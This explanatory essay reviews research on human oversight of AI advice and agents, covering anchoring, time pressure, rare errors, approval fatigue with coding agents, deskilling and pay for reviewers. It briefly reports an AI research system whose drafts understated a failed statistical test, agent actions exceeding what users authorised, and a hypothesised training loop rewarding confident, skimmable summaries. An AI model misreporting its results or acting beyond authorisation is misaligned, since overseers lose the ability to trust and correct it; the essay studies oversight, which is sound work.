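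The formula for final errors shows when such a trade is worthwhile. On the findings where radiologists usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues' one-step group (AI and image together) was right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. The figures for the two-step group, who answered first, were 94% and 66%. Answering first thus raised the catch rate by four points and the wrongful-override rate by two. With a machine error rate of p, it reduces total errors only if

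**4p > 2(1 − p)**

which means that the machine must be wrong more than a third of the time. Across all findings, this AI was wrong 6% of the time, and the two groups ended up almost equally accurate, at 91% and 90%. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so the threshold of one third is only an illustration. But any design that makes people more sceptical in general will face the same trade-off. It pays when the machine is bad and costs accuracy when the machine is good.

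Ideally, a design would help people tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. It found that the presentation changed how often people followed the advice but didn't make them better at spotting flawed advice.

### Heart sounds and a failing machine

If answering first helps when the machine performs poorly, it should help most when the machine malfunctions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with 48 participants in Germany. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block,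 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half first listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation, could listen again, and gave a final classification. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every fifth sound.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so accuracy there is the share of its errors that people caught. That share was 65% in the AI-first group and 52% in the AI-second group, compared with 50% for random guessing.

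The AI-second group's unaided answers did not get significantly worse from block to block, and from the second block on they were better than the group's final answers. So doctors who had judged the sound correctly were changing their answer after seeing a wrong recommendation. Only 12.5% of the doctors mentioned a decline in the system's reliability unprompted, and 37.5% reported one when asked directly whether the system had changed.

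The trial is too small to say with confidence that answering first made things worse. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap in the last block is roughly −2 to 27 points. The pattern of results across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted. It is fair to conclude that the forcing design did not help under the conditions where it should have helped most.

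Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the doctors lost confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI. In the AI-second group, confidence in their unaided answers had already dropped by the third block, though those answers were as good as before. Their trust in the AI didn't drop significantly until the fourth block. The researchers' tentative explanation is that a doctor who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system naturally concludes that the mistakes are their own.

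Another experiment supports one part of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from an AI's. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, with an odds ratio of 0.58. A workflow that lowers people's confidence could therefore make them more likely to switch, even if their first answers are just as good.

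The heart-sound trial has several limits. Of the participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students and almost half had no professional experience, although experience did not change the results. They did one isolated task, with no patient to examine. The blocks always came in the same order, and few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was failing. This may have confused people, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the bad advice.

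A test with dermatologists also suggests that answering before seeing the AI's advice only partly protects people from being misled by it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the dermatologists classified images on their own and then again with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was right and fell by 7% when it was wrong.

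### AI as a first or second opinion

A second trial gave doctors a much better machine. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

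All 70 doctors used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. In the AI-first arm, doctors could use it from the start. In the AI-second arm, they first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the system and had to either revise or keep them. In both arms, the system could compare the doctor's reasoning with its own and comment on each diagnosis, and the doctor could then discuss the case with it.

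| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arms did significantly better than doctors without AI. AI-first scored three points higher than AI-second, but the difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of AI-second to 8 in favour of AI-first. AI-first scored 8.9% higher on final diagnoses and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly, and this difference was significant. In the AI-second arm, consulting the AI raised the score on those parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

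This is weaker evidence about order than it appears, because the AI's second opinion was not independent. It received the doctor's answers along with the case, and they seem to have influenced it even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list in 48% of the AI-second cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. An AI that had produced its answer before receiving the doctor's might have given a more useful second opinion. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory. It had too few doctors to detect a small difference between the arms, and written cases may suit a language model better than real patients do.

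### What could reconcile the results

Answering first did not improve final decisions in either trial. Consulting a machine after answering lowered doctors' accuracy in the heart-sound trial once the machine began to fail, but it raised their scores by seven points on the written cases.

The reliability of the AI explains much of that. GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than the unaided doctors, so doctors who moved towards its answers usually improved their own. The heart-sound system was right half the time or less in the last two blocks, so moving towards its answers did harm. But reliability cannot explain why answering first gave no protection in the last block, because by the arithmetic above, answering first should help most when the machine is always wrong.

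The task may matter too. A doctor who disagrees with the AI about a written case can check the blood results for a finding that settles it, but a doctor who disagrees about a heart sound can do little except listen again. The participants rated their stethoscope skills at 3 out of 5 on average, and the AI gave only "normal" or "abnormal", with no reasoning to check.

Reviewers may also be less likely to change an answer when changing it takes extra work. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' two-step workflow changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Their provisional diagnosis stayed on the form unless they went back and altered it, and the researchers point out that reopening a finished judgment takes mental effort. The heart-sound participants had to classify every sound a second time, so changing an answer took no more work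 than keeping it. The radiologists also had a median of nine years' experience. Any of these differences could explain why they switched so rarely, and no trial has yet varied them one at a time.

Giving reviewers reasons to examine does not fully solve the problem either, because analysts in Anthropic's trial often dropped a stated preference after the agent argued against it.

### Letting someone else settle the disagreement

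In both trials, the person who had disagreed with the machine also decided which answer was right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) studied an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their shared answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 real decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person receives the AI's advice and decides.

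The tiebreak was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

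The tiebreak did better because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. In every 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. One person with advice would settle about 18 of these 34 correctly, and the tiebreaker about 21. If those rates held for other machines, the tiebreak would be better whenever the AI was right in more than about 47% of disagreements. With a machine as bad as the heart-sound system in its last block, doctors would do better to keep their own answers.

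This approach requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and a workflow that makes people commit to an answer early may discourage them from asking for one. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists using the two-step workflow were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish service in which human readers made their decisions on 10,889 women without seeing the AI's opinion. Reviewers, whose existing job was to settle disagreements, then looked at the 1,345 women whom the AI would have recalled for more tests and the readers would not. They recalled 55, and 11 of these had cancer. The AI could not anchor the original readers, and its errors did no harm unless a reviewer endorsed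 them. But three-year follow-up is not yet available, so nobody knows how many cancers the reviewers dismissed.

An English study with longer follow-up suggests the number may not be trivial. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with an AI, using past mammograms from 45,602 women. Pairs of readers settled the cases that needed arbitration. They removed most of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only after that round of screening. Some of those decisions were reasonable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 cases, but in 24 others it had marked only the cancer.

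### Approving a summary

A final approver may never see the evidence. Suppose the lender's system reads a monthly income as a weekly one. Its summary then shows an annual income more than four times too high, a low debt-to-income ratio and a recommendation to approve. The summary is internally consistent, so the approver would need to see the payslip to catch the mistake.

This puts a ceiling on the catch rate. Let v be the share of the machine's errors that leave some trace in what the approver sees, and c the share of those that the approver notices. Then

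**q = v × c**

If only 30% of errors leave a trace, an approver who notices every trace still catches only 30% of all errors. Extra time and care can raise c, the share of these traceable errors that the approver notices. Raising v, the share of errors that leave a trace, requires access to something the machine did not write, such as the original documents or the output of a separate check.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, describe a case where such a check mattered. An AI system was studying whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation in the body. Its method required the insured and comparison groups to have followed similar trends before the scheme began, and a standard statistical test showed that they had not. The system's early drafts understated this problem, so an approver who saw only an early draft would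 have read the milder version. After several rounds of review, the human investigator refused to approve the study.

Even when people do see the evidence, a summary influences them more if it comes first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews. The researchers made some summaries contradict the reviews. On a five-point scale, a summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points when they saw it before the reviews and 0.4 when they saw it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The summary influenced people more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful in only 16%.

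The participants were shoppers choosing for an imaginary friend, and real summaries rarely contradict their sources as directly as these did. But the participants all eventually read the reviews, so they could correct for a misleading summary, which an approver who receives only the summary can't do.

Another option is to move some approvals earlier. Zhu and colleagues' system needed a person's approval for the research question, the method and the decision to publish, and the first two came before any results were visible. Serious failures occurred in 16% of its runs, compared with 72% for a version without these approvals. That version also let the AI write its own code for handling data, so the approvals can't account for the whole difference. In a smaller test that separated the two changes, failures fell from 70% to 45% with human approval when the AI wrote the code, and from 35% to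 20% when it didn't. With 20 runs per condition, either difference could be due to chance. The researchers also counted a refusal to publish as a success, and did not record how the approvers reached their decisions.

Early approval should still bring some benefit, because an investigator who approves a method before seeing any results can't be swayed by how attractive those results look, and can still change the method without throwing away a finished study.

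## What do time pressure, high volume and rare errors do to a reviewer?

Moving an approval earlier in the workflow helps less if the approver has hundreds of other cases to review. A person with six hours of review time a day can spend a minute on each of 360 cases, but only six seconds on each of 3,600. The machine's error rate determines how often the reviewer has an error to catch.

| Cases per day | Time per case | Errors per day if the machine is wrong in 0.5% of cases | Errors per day if it is wrong in 0.1% |
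|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 60 seconds | about 2 | about 1 every three days |
| 3,600 | 6 seconds | 18 | about 4 |

Reviewers in these conditions can fail for four reasons. They may have too little time to check a case properly. Their attention may fade over a session, even if they have enough time for each case. Even rested, unhurried reviewers may miss errors because errors are rare. And if reviewers check a task for long enough instead of doing it, they may lose the skill they need to check it.

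It matters which of these problems is at work because fixing one may not fix the others. Cutting the caseload from 3,600 to 360 gives the reviewer ten times as long for each case, but errors remain just as rare, and the reviewer does not regain lost skills.

### Too little time per case

The pathology experiment described earlier also tested time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 experts each estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

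An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. Experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one, in line with a wrong AI, in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown running and in 19 of 280 without it.

Time pressure made the experts move further towards the AI's estimates. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved half the way, and scores 0.5 on the researchers' measure of reliance. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise.

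Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that pressure made the bad switches worse, because the final estimates after those switches were off by an average of 28 points under pressure and 19 without it. This evidence is weak because there were only 19 such cases with pressure and 19 without, and the errors varied so widely that the gap could easily be chance. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the switches may be normal variation between estimates made two weeks apart. The AI still helped overall, cutting the experts' average error under the countdown from about 15 points to about 12.

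*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer rise in over-reliance, though in only one of its two experiments. Online participants played doctors and solved logic puzzles, working out the best medicine for each sick alien from a list of symptoms and rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Over-reliance meant giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was not the best. To create pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second timer that turned red when it ran out, although participants could continue.

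In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the AI's answer first over-relied on it 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. In the second, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. Among those who saw the AI's answer first, over-reliance was higher with timers (59%) than without (41%). The difference was smaller among those who answered before seeing it (44% with timers and 36% without).

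The experiments' designs may explain their different results. In the first experiment, people who had worked under a time limit kept up the pace in later blocks without one, so those blocks were still rushed. If reviewers do the same at work, a morning rush could affect how they check cases in a quiet afternoon.

Relying on the AI was a reasonable response to the timer. In the second experiment, people who saw its answer first almost halved their time per puzzle under time pressure, from 76 seconds to 41, while their accuracy slipped from 77% to 74%. Accuracy among people without AI fell from 66% to 51%. The AI was usually right, so following it saved time with little loss of accuracy overall. But organisations add reviewers for the cases where the machine is wrong, and those were the cases where accuracy suffered.

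A third experiment found more reliance under time pressure but no clear rise in over-reliance. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. The participants then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. They changed their decision in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. The difference arose partly because the shorter look made their first answers worse, so they disagreed with the system more often.

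When the system was wrong, its verdict lowered people's accuracy by 44% of its starting level after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The differences between speeds were not statistically significant, but each person saw only two system errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of speed.

Hurried reviewers can also make mistakes when they aren't deferring to anything. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that people in a simulated baggage check were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Most of the decline came from missed items, which rose by about 9 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4. A hurried reviewer might therefore miss a machine's errors even if entirely sceptical of it.

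### Patent examiners and growing caseloads

These experiments lasted at most about an hour, and nobody's job depended on them. Patent offices provide evidence from real work, though without AI. The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. According to the summary in Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), examiners search less after such promotions, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid on average.

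It makes sense that the errors run in that direction, because an examiner who wants to refuse an application has to find a reason, usually an earlier invention, which takes time. When time runs out, granting is easier. A reviewer of machine recommendations is in much the same position if accepting takes one click and rejecting requires an argument. Promotion can change other parts of an examiner's job too, so the change in hours may not explain the whole effect.

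Naito puts the general problem as an inequality. Let V be the number of cases, L the time each one needs for a proper review, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review of every case is possible only if

**V × L ≤ C**

If a reviewer has six hours a day to check 3,600 cases and each case needs a minute, the work would take 60 hours. The reviewer can either skip nine cases in ten or spend six seconds on each.

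Hiring is the obvious answer, but it buys less time than one might expect when the workload keeps growing. If the workload grows by a fraction g each year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the day when it exceeds their capacity by

**ln 2 / ln(1 + g)**

years, which is 2.6 years at 30% growth. Slowing the growth does more. Cutting it from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time that remains, however long that was.

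This argument is meant for fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents, lawsuits and scientific papers. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. By contrast, a hospital whose caseload depends on its number of patients may well be able to hire enough reviewers. Naito treats the inequality as an untested hypothesis about institutions. Real reviewers also have some slack because they can spend less time on easy cases.

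### When errors are rare

Giving people more time may not help them find rare errors. In 2005 the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in the laboratory that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. When no more than one search in ten contains a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

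Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read did. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

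By contrast, false alarms seemed less common in the clinic. The radiologists raised one on 20% of the healthy cases there and 27% in the session, though this difference could be chance. The pattern fits the idea that radiologists who almost never see a cancer demand more evidence before they call an ambiguous shadow cancer. This is sensible as a general rule, but it harms patients whose shadow is a cancer.

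The clinic and the session differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. They also point out that nobody could run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer.

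Some machine errors are rarer than these cancers were. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not professional screeners. Still, a machine that is wrong in 0.5% of cases may make ten kinds of error, each appearing on average in one case in 2,000. A reviewer may be fairly good at noticing the most common kind but miss most of the rarer ones.

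As a machine improves, its reviewer can therefore miss a larger share of its errors, though the final decisions may still get better. Suppose that the machine's error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1% and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 12% to 30% (the two miss rates from the mammography study, used here only as an illustration). In 10,000 cases, the machine used to make 50 errors, of which the reviewer missed 6. It now makes 10, of which the reviewer misses 3. The machine's errors have fallen by 80%, but the missed errors have fallen by only half. More errors would get through than before only if the reviewer's miss rate rose more than fivefold.

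The effect is hard to remove. The paper on individual differences describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that worked was using short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

All of this evidence comes from people searching images, where a target can be hidden in clutter. Checking a loan file is different, because a reviewer who compares the stated income with the payslip will see a mismatch however rare such errors are. But the reviewer may reasonably skip the comparison if it almost never turns up an error, and that decision depends partly on incentives.

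### Approval fatigue

Experiments on long watches also use rare signals, so the effect of fading attention is easy to confuse with the effect of rarity. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in classic vigilance experiments appears briefly, so an observer whose mind wanders can miss it altogether. A mammogram or a loan file stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching therefore may not apply directly to people who review cases one by one, though they can still stop reading properly.

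People who supervise AI agents are especially exposed to these pressures. An agent carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask permission for some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They have to judge whether each step is safe while trying to finish a task, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts. Some treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

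It is a position paper with no new data, but developers have published some figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A number like 97% sounds like proof that nobody is reading, but it reveals very little about the quality of review. Most requests are for harmless, routine commands, and a careful person would approve those too. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, q the share of those that the user refuses, and r the share of safe requests that the user refuses, then

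**approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − r) + p(1 − q)**

Suppose that 0.5% of requests are dangerous and that users refuse 3% of the safe ones because they want something done differently. A user who catches every dangerous request will approve 96.5% of all requests, and a user who catches none will approve 97.0%. These rates are too close to show which user is which. A 97% rate would prove poor review only if more than 3% of the requests deserved refusal. The difference between 93% and 97% also doesn't show that users became more tired, because the agent may have improved.

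Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that the same people do engage when requests are less frequent and concern what they want built. But users may reject a plan only because they want a different one, so the rejection rate isn't evidence that they would spot a dangerous plan.

To measure what reviewers catch, a study needs requests whose right answer is known. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment set up for the study, and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

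Fading attention probably explains some of the decline. But people who got through 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start, which would produce some decline without anyone getting tired. Fatigue also cannot explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command early on. They may already have had the habit of clicking through, or thought that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

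The same study tested the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default in place of these requests. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so the two together would have stopped 943. The testers also refused a smaller share of the commands that the check missed (5%) than of those it blocked (15%). Strigini and colleagues warned about this pattern in mammography, where the person is weakest on the cases the machine gets wrong, but six cases are too few to be sure of it here.

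Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers, who were not protecting their own code, may have been less careful than a programmer with a live database. In an earlier, more cautious post, the company reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. It said that switching to the check would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

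Some users respond to frequent permission requests by turning them off. By June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. An organisation might believe that a person approves each action when that person has given blanket approval in advance.

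Mitchell and colleagues worry that reviewers' fatigue could also shape the agents they review. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident, skimmable summaries, which would make the next reviewers even less careful. This is plausible, but the paper gives no example of a deployed agent in which this full loop has occurred.

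Poor feedback is the strongest reason to doubt that people will adapt to overseeing agents as they learned when to trust search engines. Someone who approves a dangerous command and sees no harm learns that approving was fine. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan that is still unfolding, but this difference shows only that adapting will be harder.

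### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who no longer knows how to do the task will not recover with rest, as a tired one would. Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators in 1983, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies it to office work. Its example is a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and the question is when that lawyer would lose the ability to sense that a clause has been strategically left out. Mitchell and colleagues add that beginners may never acquire the skill, because the AI does the work they would have learned from.

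The argument is hard to test. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people's brain connectivity is lower when they write essays with a language model. But we would expect any labour-saving tool to reduce mental effort during a task, and this reduction doesn't show that people have become worse at judging essays.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy comes closer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible polyps on the screen during the procedure. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Before the AI arrived, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval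 about 2 to 10).

The researchers suggested that regular use of the AI had made the doctors less attentive and less motivated when they worked without it. Critics pointed out that this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the heavier workload explains the result, it is evidence about time pressure and not about lost skill.

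Three months is also a short time for doctors who have performed thousands of colonoscopies to lose the skill. It seems more likely that they got used to waiting for the AI's highlight and searched less actively when there wasn't one. That would harm patients just as much but might be quicker to reverse. Researchers could test this by taking the AI away for several weeks and checking whether the detection rate recovered.

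The study measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. The two are probably connected, because a less skilled reviewer has less reason to disagree with the AI. In the pathology experiment, experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI. In the face-matching experiment, when the system was wrong, people switched to its answer in 33% of cases where their first answer had been a guess and 7% of cases where they had been definite. Reviewers who notice their skill slipping might therefore defer more, while those who don't notice may keep disagreeing as confidently as before and be wrong more often when they do.

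## How do pay, targets and liability change what a reviewer does?

A reviewer with enough time and skill may still approve a wrong recommendation because checking it isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model this as a choice between accepting the machine's answer and working the case out alone. Let P_AI be the chance that the machine is right, and P_H the chance that the reviewer would be right working alone. A correct decision brings the reviewer a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working the case out takes effort that the reviewer values at λ. A reviewer who cares about nothing else accepts whenever

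**P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)**

Suppose a loan officer gains 6 points from a correct decision, loses 4 from a wrong one, and spends effort worth 1 point on reviewing a file. The effort is a tenth of the 10-point difference between a correct and a wrong decision, so an officer who would be right 90% of the time does at least as well by accepting the answers of any machine that is right at least 80% of the time. If the machine is right 82% of the time, accepting all its answers gives the officer an average of 4.2 points per file, compared with 4.0 for reviewing them. The lender then gets 18 wrong decisions in every 100 instead of 10, even though the officer has correctly judged both the machine's accuracy and their own.

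Targets affect λ, the cost of effort. If the lender pays per file, and accepting takes ten seconds while checking takes a minute, the officer loses the pay for five other files by checking one. If the lender also set a target for how closely staff keep to the machine's answers, departing from those answers would count against the officer even when it took no extra time.

### Why paying for accuracy gets expensive

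Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that the obvious remedy, paying reviewers for correct decisions, costs more as the machine improves. When the machine is nearly always right, a reviewer who does nothing still collects nearly all of the reward.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, the reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. More effort raises the catch rate q(e) but costs the reviewer c(e). The employer can see whether the final output is right, but not how much effort the reviewer made. The reviewer never spoils a correct output, so r is zero.

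In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If the machine is wrong with probability p and the employer pays R for each correct output, the reviewer's expected gain per task is

**R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2**

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate Rp and the cost of effort at the rate e, so the reviewer stops adding effort at e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the machine's errors, the employer has to pay as follows.

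| | Machine wrong in 5% of tasks | Machine wrong in 0.1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per correct output | 10 | 500 |
| Expected pay per task | 9.75 | 499.75 |
| Expected pay per task for doing nothing | 9.50 | 499.50 |
| Pay per machine error caught | 390 | about 1 million |

In both columns, the effort costs the reviewer 0.125 per task and earns them an extra 0.25. The rest of their pay is for answers the machine got right by itself. Pay per error caught rises faster than pay per task because the employer pays more for each task while the reviewer catches fewer errors.

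Yin and colleagues show that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. This holds even if the scheme checks only a random sample of tasks. They also prove that the required pay must grow under any other rule based on accuracy alone, including one that sets a bonus for a high average or compares reviewers with one another, but the minimum growth they prove for these rules is much slower. For a reviewer who values every extra pound equally, it follows the logarithm of 1/p, which rises 2.3-fold as the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, while 1/p rises fiftyfold. The large figures in the table therefore apply to linear pay, and the general theorem does not rule out other schemes that cost much less.

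The model also rules out fines. If the employer could fine them 500 for each wrong output, reviewers would choose the same effort of 0.5 at an error rate of 0.1% and expect to pay only 0.25 per task in fines. But someone who earns less than 1 per task can't pay a fine of 500.

Other economists reach similar conclusions by different routes. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI can raise the pay of finance workers, because an investment is more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes satisfactory work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. In their model, careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds with probability s. To make care worthwhile, the employer has to pay a premium for success of at least

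**(cost of careful work − cost of careless work)/(1 − s)**

Suppose AI cuts the effort needed for careless work from 4 to 1 and for careful work from 6 to 5. The gap between them doubles from 2 to 4, and so does the extra pay needed to get workers to take care. Some firms will then stop paying for care and design narrower, worse-paid jobs, even where careful work would have created more value.

Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work lists three unattractive options for an employer who wants oversight: adopt advanced AI slowly or not at all, let it run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. This should help because if people know where the machine tends to fail, they can check the cases where an error is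 likely, and the reward can be small.

### Paying reviewers to catch seeded errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to reward something the employer controls. The employer deliberately makes the machine's answer wrong in a small share of tasks, ρ, and pays a bonus b for each of these seeded errors that the reviewer corrects. In the simple case, the reviewer then chooses

**e = ρb**

With seeded errors in 2% of tasks and a bonus of 25, effort is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 whether the machine is wrong in 5% of tasks or 0.1%, because the formula no longer includes the machine's own error rate. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task. The employer must also pay a basic wage and the cost of preparing the seeded errors, but neither has to increase as the machine improves.

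This works only if reviewers can't tell which tasks contain seeded errors. Yin and colleagues describe two ways an employer can make these errors: altering a correct answer, or reusing one of the machine's past mistakes that someone has since corrected. They argue that a reviewer would generally have to check the answer to recognise either kind, and that old mistakes are especially hard to spot because they are real.

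That seems right for old mistakes as long as the machine stays the same, but a newer model may make different mistakes, and the old ones could become easy to spot. Suppose half of the seeded errors are obvious. Reviewers then collect the bonus on those without trying, and only the other half reward effort. Effort falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25, while the employer's average bonus cost per task rises by a quarter, from 0.25 to about 0.31.

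Reviewers could also learn to look only for the kinds of error that the employer seeds. If a lender always seeds wrong incomes, its loan officers may check every payslip but never look for undeclared debts. This problem cannot arise in the model because effort is a single quantity that catches seeded and natural errors equally well.

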